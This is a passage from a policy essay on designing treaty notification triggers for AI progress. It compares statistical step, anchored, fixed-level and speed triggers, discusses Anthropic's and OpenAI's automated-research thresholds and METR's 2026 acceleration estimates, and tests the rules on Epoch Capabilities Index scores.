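The textbook figures are given in readings, and a factory can take thousands of them. If a company releases three major models a year, ten readings take more than three years, and the 44 that a 3-sigma test needs take almost 15. The 930 readings between false alarms would take 310 years, which is far more caution than anyone needs. The parties could lower h to get a quicker response, at the expense of more false alarms.

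*A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which makes it possible to calculate the effect. For a test that looks only for rises:

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / 2Δ²

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. With k = 0.5 and three models a year, it gives these averages:

| Alarm limit h | Time to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Time between false alarms |
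|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 years | 310 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 13 years |

For one company, a false alarm every 13 years seems worth accepting to detect the change two years sooner, provided the alarm leads only to an inquiry. If the parties tested five companies separately, they would get a false alarm about every two and a half years. Even with h = 2, the average delay is a year and a half, which is a long time when models improve as fast as they did in 2026.

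Engineers can also speed up the test by starting S at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, and reduces the average interval between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430. But the benefit is greatest if the change has already happened when the test begins, and it fades once S has fallen back to zero.

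These calculations all assume that the parties know the expected pace and the standard deviation, but in practice they would have to estimate both from a few earlier models. The average of four gains typically misses the true pace by about half a standard deviation, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of gains. If the estimated pace is too low by that much, ordinary progress looks like a shift of half a standard deviation, and false alarms occur about once every 38 readings. If it is too high by that much, a real shift of one standard deviation looks half as large, and the test takes about 38 readings to detect it instead of ten.

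The parties might not know how gains vary around the average either. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) avoids assuming a particular distribution by ranking each new reading among earlier ones. If false alarms are set to occur once every 370 readings, its single-reading test can't raise an alarm until there are about 370 earlier readings, because being the highest of a handful is not unusual enough. Its cumulative sum needs only 7 to 14, depending on k. At three models a year, collecting even that many takes two to five years, and no alarm is possible sooner.

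When models are released at irregular intervals, the expected gain has to grow with the time between them. If expected growth is 10 points a year, a gain of 6 points is 3.5 points above the expected gain after three months, but 4 points below it after a year.

The allowance k also has to grow with the time between releases, or a developer could avoid the alarm by spreading the same progress over more models. Suppose its progress over a year exceeds the expected pace by six standard deviations of a single reading. If the whole excess appears in one release, S rises to 5.5 and exceeds a limit of 5. Six equal releases would raise S only to 3, because the test subtracts k six times, and twelve would leave S at zero. Setting the allowance per year removes most of this advantage.

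Errors in successive gains are also linked, because each model's score affects two gains. If a model scores two points too high by luck, its gain over its predecessor looks two points too large and the next model's gain looks two points too small. Textbook run lengths assume independent readings, so they are only a rough guide here. The parties could test a proposed rule on simulated releases with realistic errors before agreeing to it.

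An anchored total is simpler to use with so few readings. It needs no estimate of the expected pace, and its error comes from only two measurements, the anchor's and the newest model's, however many models came between them. In the earlier example, the difference between two scores had a margin of about 5.7 points. A single 7-point step barely exceeds that margin, but five such steps total 35 points, about six times the margin.

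## Triggers on the speed of progress

An anchored total measures how far capability has risen since the last notification, but not how long the rise took. A 20-point gain triggers the same notice whether it took three months or three years, but a government preparing its hospitals for attacks would want to know which. A speed trigger measures the pace of progress. The simplest kind fires at a fixed pace, such as 15 points a year. The ones AI companies have written are acceleration triggers, which fire when the pace reaches some multiple of an earlier pace.

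### Window, reference, persistence and cause

The window is the period over which the parties measure a gain. In the earlier example, the difference between two scores had a margin of error of about 5.7 points. That makes the pace uncertain by 5.7 points a year if the window is one year, but by about 23 points a year if it is three months, which is more than twice the growth the parties expected. A longer window reduces this noise but takes longer to show a change of pace. Six months after a change, three quarters of a two-year window still covers the time before it.

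The parties compare the new pace of progress with a reference, which could be the average of past years, the fastest stretch on record, or an estimate of how fast progress would have been without some new factor. An unusually slow period makes a poor reference because a return to ordinary progress would then look like acceleration.

A trigger on the speed of progress also needs a rule for how long a faster pace must last before it counts. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year, apart from one extra jump of 10 points. Every 12-month window that contains the jump shows a pace of 20 points a year, although models improved no faster than usual before or after it. Requiring the faster pace to last for more than 12 months prevents this false alarm, but it also delays the notice when progress really has sped up.

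Some triggers also depend on why progress sped up. A company may move faster because it has bought more chips, hired more people, or started using AI models to do part of the research. The last cause is especially concerning because better models can speed up the research that produces even better ones, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4, has a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways. One is a fixed level, at which its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a speed trigger, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". It has these conditions:

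- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capability to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI in research.
- The new rate is also twice the fastest extended rate Anthropic has observed without such help. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity.
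- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

A footnote defines doubling the rate of progress as making two normal years' progress in one. If a developer uses three times as much computation in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18 times.

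AI would have to contribute a lot to produce that gain. If computation still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which normally takes three years. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would give a combined gain of 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half times the normal overall pace. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. The first 2026 wording, "compressing two years of '2018 – 2024 AI progress' into one", could have meant either, and Anthropic clarified it in April.

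In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic addressed a different ambiguity. People had asked whether the threshold would count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, but still much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided it would not, because slowdowns from other causes might keep cancelling out AI's contribution. Comparing the new pace with both references gives the same answer, as some invented figures in points a year show.

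| Expected pace without AI's help | Fastest extended pace without AI's help | Actual pace | At least twice both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | no, progress is no faster than before |
| 14 | 10 | 20 | no, other factors explain much of the rise |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | yes |

Anthropic has reason to exclude the case in the second row, where a company doubles its pace mainly by buying chips, because it wants to detect the start of self-improvement. But a treaty meant to protect preparation time should include this case, because the other government has just as little time to prepare whether the speedup comes from chips or from AI doing the research.

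The three-generation minimum applies only to the reference pace. Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the new pace and only has to expect it, not observe it.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also contains a speed trigger, as part of the Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example and requires the pace to hold for several months.

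| Choice | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Required speed-up | 2x | 5x |
| Reference pace | expected pace and fastest extended pace, both without significant AI help | progress in 2024 |
| Window | one year | one model generation |
| Persistence | no minimum for the new pace | several months |
| Cause | AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part | the model causes the improvement |

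A company moving at three times its old pace could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's. As with hacking, a treaty that relied on companies' own declarations would treat the two developers differently. OpenAI's baseline is easier to apply, because 2024 is over and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI. But OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last "several months", which allows a lot of progress before the trigger fires. If that means three months, a company at OpenAI's threshold will by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

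OpenAI has an earlier level, High, for a model that helps the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. This level measures help to researchers, not the pace of progress, so a company could reach it without progress visibly accelerating.

### Anthropic's estimates in 2026

Anthropic tracks its pace of progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that general progress had sped up, but it traced the gains it could identify to human research, which did not meet the condition on cause. Its earlier evidence was weaker. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey about model use provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

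By August, the estimated speed-up from AI was close to the twofold threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that month's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the help from AI as significant but put the speed-up below twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

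METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress at the old pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

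*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the autumn system cards gave speed-up figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, in a result published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work with internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate as 1.5 to 2.8.

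| Date in 2026 | Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | less than 2x |
| August | METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97x |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5x |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7x |
| November | METR's assessment, including unreleased models | 1.9x |

These figures don't form a series, because they come from different indicators and different sets of models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three such models had finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace. A speed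 trigger that counts only released models could therefore miss an acceleration that the developer can already see.

Whether 1.9 counts as a doubling depends on the decision rule. A rule that uses the central estimate would not fire, and neither would one that requires 95% confidence that the pace has doubled. A rule-out trigger would fire, because the interval includes two and the developer can't show that the pace has less than doubled.

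The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, doubling that pace might not meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires twice the fastest extended pace.

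### Evidence on the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considered this very uncertain.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, compared with almost none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This share can rise before any benchmark does because it measures how Anthropic does its research. It doesn't show how much faster the research goes, because a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and gain little speed if the remaining ones delay the whole project.

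Staff impressions are even harder to use. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own productivity, the company's pace only roughly doubled.

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress is secret. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the material METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going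 faster.

A condition on cause could stop a speed trigger from ever firing, because rival governments would object more strongly than rival companies. The sender could always say it had not established the cause, and the recipient couldn't see the evidence. It would be safer to require notification based on the pace of progress alone and investigate the cause afterward.

### A threshold met by expectation

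On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

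Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

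Zinner also traces a change in Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. Benchmarks can only measure a model after researchers have built it, which is a good argument for letting expectations count towards a trigger.

A developer's expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. A company preparing to sell shares also has mixed motives, since fast progress may attract investors but also worry regulators. Under a treaty, the two governments could ask developers to submit dated forecasts to a reviewer both governments trust. The reviewer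 could then compare the forecasts with later results without either government having to see the forecasts.

### How long a faster pace takes to show

Without forecasts, a faster pace becomes visible only once the extra progress is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. If the old pace is known and the new pace is steady, the delay is roughly:

delay = margin of uncertainty / (new pace − old pace)

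Suppose capability used to rise by 8 points a year and now rises by 15, an excess of 7 points a year. If the parties ignore the excess until it adds up to 4 points, they will notice the change after 4/7 of a year, or about seven months. A smaller acceleration takes longer to notice, and capability rises further in the meantime.

| New pace (old pace: 8 points a year) | Time until the excess passes 4 points | Total gain by then |
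|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 24 months | 20 points |
| 15 points a year | 7 months | about 9 points |
| 24 points a year | 3 months | 6 points |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that somebody measures capability continuously and checks the result. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, which is close to the change from 8 to 15 points a year in the example. Its analysis used data up to December 2025, so the finding came at least about 20 months after the change. In that time, capability would have risen by 25 points at 15 points a year, compared with about 13 at the old pace.

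Part of that delay may only reflect when Epoch chose to look. But some of it is hard to avoid, because an analyst needs enough models from before and after a change to distinguish it from one good release. Nobody looking at the scores in spring 2024 could have identified April as the date of the change.

A developer can detect an acceleration sooner by using its own data. METR dates the start of Anthropic's recent acceleration to October 2025, and Anthropic had measured faster progress by April 2026, about six months later. The independent estimate took 13 months. With delays this long, it hardly matters whether a government has 24 or 72 hours to pass the finding on. A treaty would save far more time by requiring developers to measure their pace of progress every month or two and to include unreleased models.

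### The doubling time for hacking

A speed trigger for one dangerous skill is easier to interpret than one for general capability. Britain's AISI tracks how long a human expert would need to complete the hacking tasks that models can do. It first estimated that this time doubled every eight months, and later revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In May 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

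Whether the first revision was a doubling of speed depends on the definition.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year | Pace compared with the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8x | 1x |
| 4.7 months | 5.9x | 1.7x |
| 4 months | 8x | 2x |

Yearly growth more than doubled, from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. But this falls short of Anthropic's definition, which requires two years of progress at the old rate to happen in one year, or a doubling time of four months. A treaty that referred only to "double the growth rate" would allow either interpretation, and a government that preferred not to send a notice would choose Anthropic's.

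The revision was serious in practice, although the acceleration was less than twofold. In the earlier example, models needed four doublings to get from one-hour tasks to a danger level of 16 hours. That takes 32 months at the original rate and about 19 at the revised rate, so a two-year programme to protect hospitals would finish in time only at the original rate. The parties could choose the multiple by working backwards from how long such programmes take, instead of starting from a round number like two.

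### When the faster pace becomes normal

Once progress has sped up, the parties have to decide whether to keep updating the reference pace. If they do, the trigger soon stops firing, even if progress stays fast. Suppose the reference is the average pace over the past two years and the trigger fires at one and a half times that pace. With a reference of 8 points a year, it fires at 12. If the pace rises to 15 and stays there, the reference also reaches 15 within two years, and the threshold rises to 22.5 points a year. Capability could then climb another 60 points in four years without a notice.

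If they instead never update the reference, a pace of 15 exceeds the limit of 12 at every measurement, and the sender must send a notification each time. The first is news to the recipient and the next few confirm that the faster pace has lasted, but later ones are routine. If the pace then rose from 15 to 20, the notification might look like all the others.

An anchored baseline works here as it does for step triggers, with the last reported pace serving as the reference until the next notification. The recipient is then notified of each substantial acceleration once. A fast but steady pace would not set off this trigger again, so a second trigger is needed for the total gain since the last notification. At 15 points a year, a trigger set at 20 points would fire every 16 months.

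Anthropic instead excludes any period in which AI contributed significantly to research, so only progress from other causes can raise the reference. Zinner notes that in August 2026 Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI. If that faster pace lasted for three model generations, it could become the fastest extended rate on record, and the company would then have to double it again to meet the threshold. However, Anthropic also believed that AI had been a key factor in keeping the pace up afterwards, which would exclude the later part of the period.

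The company therefore has to judge when AI's contribution became significant, since version 3.4 doesn't specify the years. Two governments would be unlikely to agree on this after the fact. They could avoid the argument by writing the reference pace into their agreement as a number, together with the test and the years used to measure it.

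## Four triggers applied to AI progress from 2023 to 2026

Anyone can try these triggers on real models, because Epoch AI publishes a score for nearly every major model since early 2023. In the formula behind its Capabilities Index, C is a model's capability, and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 145 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI also says that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper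 behind the index, notes that the calculation uses no release dates or computing figures. The index therefore doesn't assume that progress is steady.

The test below uses four simple rules:

- The step trigger fires when a new record is at least 5 points above the previous one.
- The anchored trigger fires when the record is at least 5 points above the model that set off the last notice. It starts from GPT-4.
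- The fixed-level trigger fires when the record first reaches 160.
- The speed trigger fires when the record is at least 10 points higher than it was 12 months earlier.

The scores come from data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 and are rounded to one decimal place. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and the table lists o1-mini, which scored higher.

| Record model | Release | Score | Gain over previous record | Gain since last anchored notice | Gain in 12 months | Triggers that fire |
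|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | none |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | none |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 10.5 | step, anchored, speed (stays on) |
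| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 16.5 | step, anchored |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 | none |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 19.5 | none |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 18.7 | none |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 20.0 | anchored |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.7 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | none |
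| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 18.4 | anchored |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 13.6 | none |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 15.9 | none |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 14.7 | anchored, fixed level |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.4 | none |

The step trigger fires twice, both times in late 2024. Over the next 18 months the record rises almost 20 points without another notice, because no later model beats the previous record by more than 3.2. The anchored trigger uses the same five points and fires five times, three to eight months apart.

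GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, just too late to be included in these data. Epoch scored it at 167, at most about 4.5 points above the previous record, so the step trigger would still not have fired. The anchored trigger probably would have, since 167 is 5.3 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

Frequent releases explain most of the difference. The median record has lasted about seven weeks since GPT-4 lost the lead, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that pace, a new record every seven weeks adds about 1.9 points on average. The average step would reach five points only if new records came more than four months apart. Competition between three companies was enough to keep the step trigger from firing, without any company splitting up a gain on purpose.

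### Larger and smaller steps

The contrast between the two baselines doesn't depend on choosing exactly five points.

| Points required | Notices from the step trigger | Notices from the anchored trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |

Even with a threshold of three points, the step trigger does not fire from o1 until GPT-5.5 Pro, although capability rises 19 points over that period. With a threshold of two points it would fire eight times, but a two-point gain is smaller than the measurement error on most of these models. The anchored trigger also fires less often with a larger step, but it never stops firing altogether while capability keeps rising.

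Small scoring errors affect the dates of this trigger's notices more than the number of notices. In June 2025, o3-pro fell 0.16 points short of the five-point line. If o1 had scored 0.2 points lower, well within its margin of error, o3-pro would have triggered the third notice two months before GPT-5 did. Gemini 3 Pro would then have triggered the fourth notice instead of GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro the fifth instead of GPT-5.5 Pro. There would still have been five notices, but the last three would each have come three to eight weeks earlier. This is tolerable for a treaty, provided nobody treats the model named in a notice as uniquely important.

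### Whose record counts

So far, each new model has competed with the best from any company. If each company's models are compared only with its own earlier ones, the five-point step trigger fires more often. These are the results since the start of 2024:

| Baseline | Notices | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Best model from anyone | 2 | o1-mini, o1 |
| OpenAI's best | 2 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Anthropic's best | 3 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 |
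| Google's best | 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Best Chinese model | 2 | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-R1 |

Some of these are weak. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds the threshold by only a hundredth of a point, and part of Google's first jump may come from the lack of a score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in the data. But separate baselines reveal large advances that are not visible in the world record, such as the 8.4-point gain from Google's best earlier model to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

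A treaty between the United States and China would more naturally use a separate baseline for each country. American companies set every record in the main table, so the American results are the same as the world's. On the Chinese side, the step trigger fires for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and does not fire again, even though the best Chinese score rises another 17.6 points by July 2026, when Moonshot releases Kimi K3. An anchored trigger starting from R1 would have fired three more times. Under a step trigger, neither country would have had to notify the other after January 2025.

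### When the speed trigger switches off

The speed trigger turns on with o1-mini in September 2024 and stays on, because the 12-month gain never falls below ten points again. The rule therefore produces one notice and no further information. If the rule had used o1-preview instead, the gain would have been 9.6 points, just short of the threshold, and the notice would have come with o1 in December.

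With 15 points required, the trigger goes on and off:

| Switches on | Switches off | Time on |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | 12 September 2025 | almost 9 months |
| 18 November 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 29 days |
| 5 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 26 days |
| 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 1 day |

Each of the four dates in the middle column is the anniversary of an old record. On that date, the score from 12 months earlier that is used for comparison goes up, so the gain shrinks even though progress hasn't slowed. On the anniversary of o1, for example, the gain fell from 18.4 points to 12.4, six days after a new record. A government that took the end of the alert as good news would have been misled.

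The trigger turns on and off repeatedly because its 15-point threshold is so close to the trend of 14 points a year. With a 20-point threshold, it would have turned on only once, for five weeks in 2025, and only because GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch fixes their scores exactly 20 points apart. None of the four alerts in the table would have met a rule that required the faster pace to last more than 12 months. The ten-point trigger would have met that rule in September 2025, a year after it first turned on.

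### Which level, and how sure

When the fixed-level trigger fires depends almost entirely on the number the parties pick. A level of 150 would have fired in August 2025, 155 in December, and 160 in April 2026. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, raising the level by one point delays the notice by about 26 days.

No research connects 160 on this index with a dangerous ability. It is a round number, and choosing it after seeing the data makes it look more sensible than it would have at the start. Epoch puts the trend for models without step-by-step reasoning at six points a year. A negotiator who had extended that pace from GPT-4 would have expected a model to reach 160 in late 2028, two and a half years later than one did.

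The decision rule matters about as much as the level. Epoch gives a 90% interval for each score, which for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158.95 to 164.88.

| What must reach 160 | First model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval (160 can't be ruled out) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 |
| The central estimate | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 |
| The lower end of the interval | none in the data | – |

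The step trigger has the same weakness. One of the largest steps in the series, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, could plausibly be only three points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score has no interval because Epoch uses it to define the scale, but o1-mini's could be as low as 133.

### Scores that change afterwards

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 in the September data, 153.43 in the summer data, and 153.99 in another edition. These differences are small compared with the intervals, but the rules use exact cutoffs, so even a small difference can change whether a trigger is met.

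GPT-5.5 Pro is an example of how this can affect a fixed level. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported its score as 160, while Miller (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Sets New AI Benchmark Over OpenAI*, gave 159. Epoch's later data put it at 161.3 and then 161.7. At 159, the model would not have set off the trigger, and the first notice would have come 47 days later, for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September data but trails it by 0.3 in the summer edition, where it doesn't set a record.

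The summer edition also delays a notice from the anchored trigger by eight weeks. Every edition fixes GPT-5 at 150, so the next notice is due at 155. GPT-5.2 Pro reaches 155 in the September data but scores only 154.7 in the summer data, where GPT-5.3 Codex sets off the notice instead.

Larger revisions are possible too. In November 2026 Epoch changed the statistical method behind the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Globaia, whose online dashboard uses Epoch's data, now lists GPT-4 at 122 and the best current model at 174. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still fixed at 130, it would be eight points above GPT-4 instead of four, and the anchored trigger would first have fired no later than June 2024. The two headline numbers, 167 in September and 174 now, also don't show how much of the rise is new capability and how much is recalculation.

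The parties could avoid the worst of this by always taking both scores from the same edition. They would also have to agree what to do when a revision shows that a notice should have gone out a year earlier. Sending it late, marked as a correction, seems better than pretending the old score still holds. The new method helps with close calls because it produces many plausible sets of scores for all the models at once. Evaluators can count how often the new model is at least five points ahead of the old one, and a treaty could require a notice when that happens in, say, half the sets.

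### Compared with what developers declared

If general capability tracked danger closely, the notices would fall near the dates on which developers themselves reported a danger. Mostly they don't.

| Event | Date | What the four rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards as it releases Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No new notice; Opus 4 scores 143.0, four points below the record |
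| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill | April 2026 | Nothing for this model, which has no general score |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with new safeguards against misuse | June 2026 | No new notice; the record rises by 0.8 |
| OpenAI names Astra Critical for cybersecurity | September 2026 | The anchored trigger probably fires on Astra's release two days later |

At the June launch, Anthropic wrote that models of the Mythos class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". A fixed level of 160 applied to each company separately would have fired for Fable 5 that day, the best match of any rule. The same level applied to the world record would have fired in April, for an OpenAI model.

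Astra is the only other near match, but the match came late, because by the release date OpenAI had already been unable to rule out the Critical level for four weeks. At launch, OpenAI called the model "a significant jump in cyber capabilities". It was a somewhat larger step than usual on the general index.

The two biggest jumps, o1-mini and o1, came at least five months before the first event in the table. One could take them as early warnings, since the later, more dangerous models also used their reasoning methods, but four events are far too few to test that interpretation.

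### Models and skills missing from the record

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, so it could hardly have picked up the danger of Mythos Preview. On a separate cyber index, Epoch found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. A trigger based on the cyber index would have had a jump to report in April 2026, when the general index shows none. The general index can also give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field, and a high score to a model tuned for popular benchmarks.

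A five-point gain also may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch designed the scale so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The forum post *General capability* objects that the spacing comes from the statistical model, much as the 15 points between IQs of 85 and 100 needn't represent the same difference as the 15 between 115 and 130. If the objection is right, a constant five-point step could be too sensitive at one end of the record and too lax at the other.

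Restricted models pose a more practical problem, because outsiders can't run benchmarks on them and Epoch requires at least four usable benchmark results before it gives a model a general score. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, has the strongest hacking skills of any model, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators could not test it independently. They could test Fable 5, but on about 8% of the tasks in one leading index, its safeguards passed the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public score of a model like this may therefore understate the capabilities the company has. Epoch's data also list an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, with no score.

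Even public models can be released months after they are developed. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three days after releasing o1, but people outside the company could not use it until April 2025. The April version may have been better than the one announced, so the December version's exact score is unknown. If it was close to 147, the record rose by about 17 points in little more than three months, rather than the seven months shown in the public data.

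Finally, no government could have applied these rules in 2024, because the scale depends on GPT-5, which was not released until August 2025. Every notice before then is a reconstruction. The two governments could test the rules more fairly by fixing them now, running them privately on the next year's models, including unreleased ones, and comparing the notices with their own evaluators' findings.

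## Two international regimes that use both kinds of trigger

No government has yet had to apply any of these rules to AI, but governments have used fixed and relative triggers together for decades to warn each other about disease outbreaks and military exercises. The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. The Vienna Document covers military activity in Europe and Central Asia, and its parties are the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Each regime has a fixed rule that leaves little to judgement and an open one for events its drafters did not anticipate.

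### The disease list and the four questions

*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* points out that the 1969 health regulations applied to only three communicable diseases. They did not cover SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease that spread between countries in 2003. In 2005, states rewrote the regulations to cover any dangerous event, whatever its cause.

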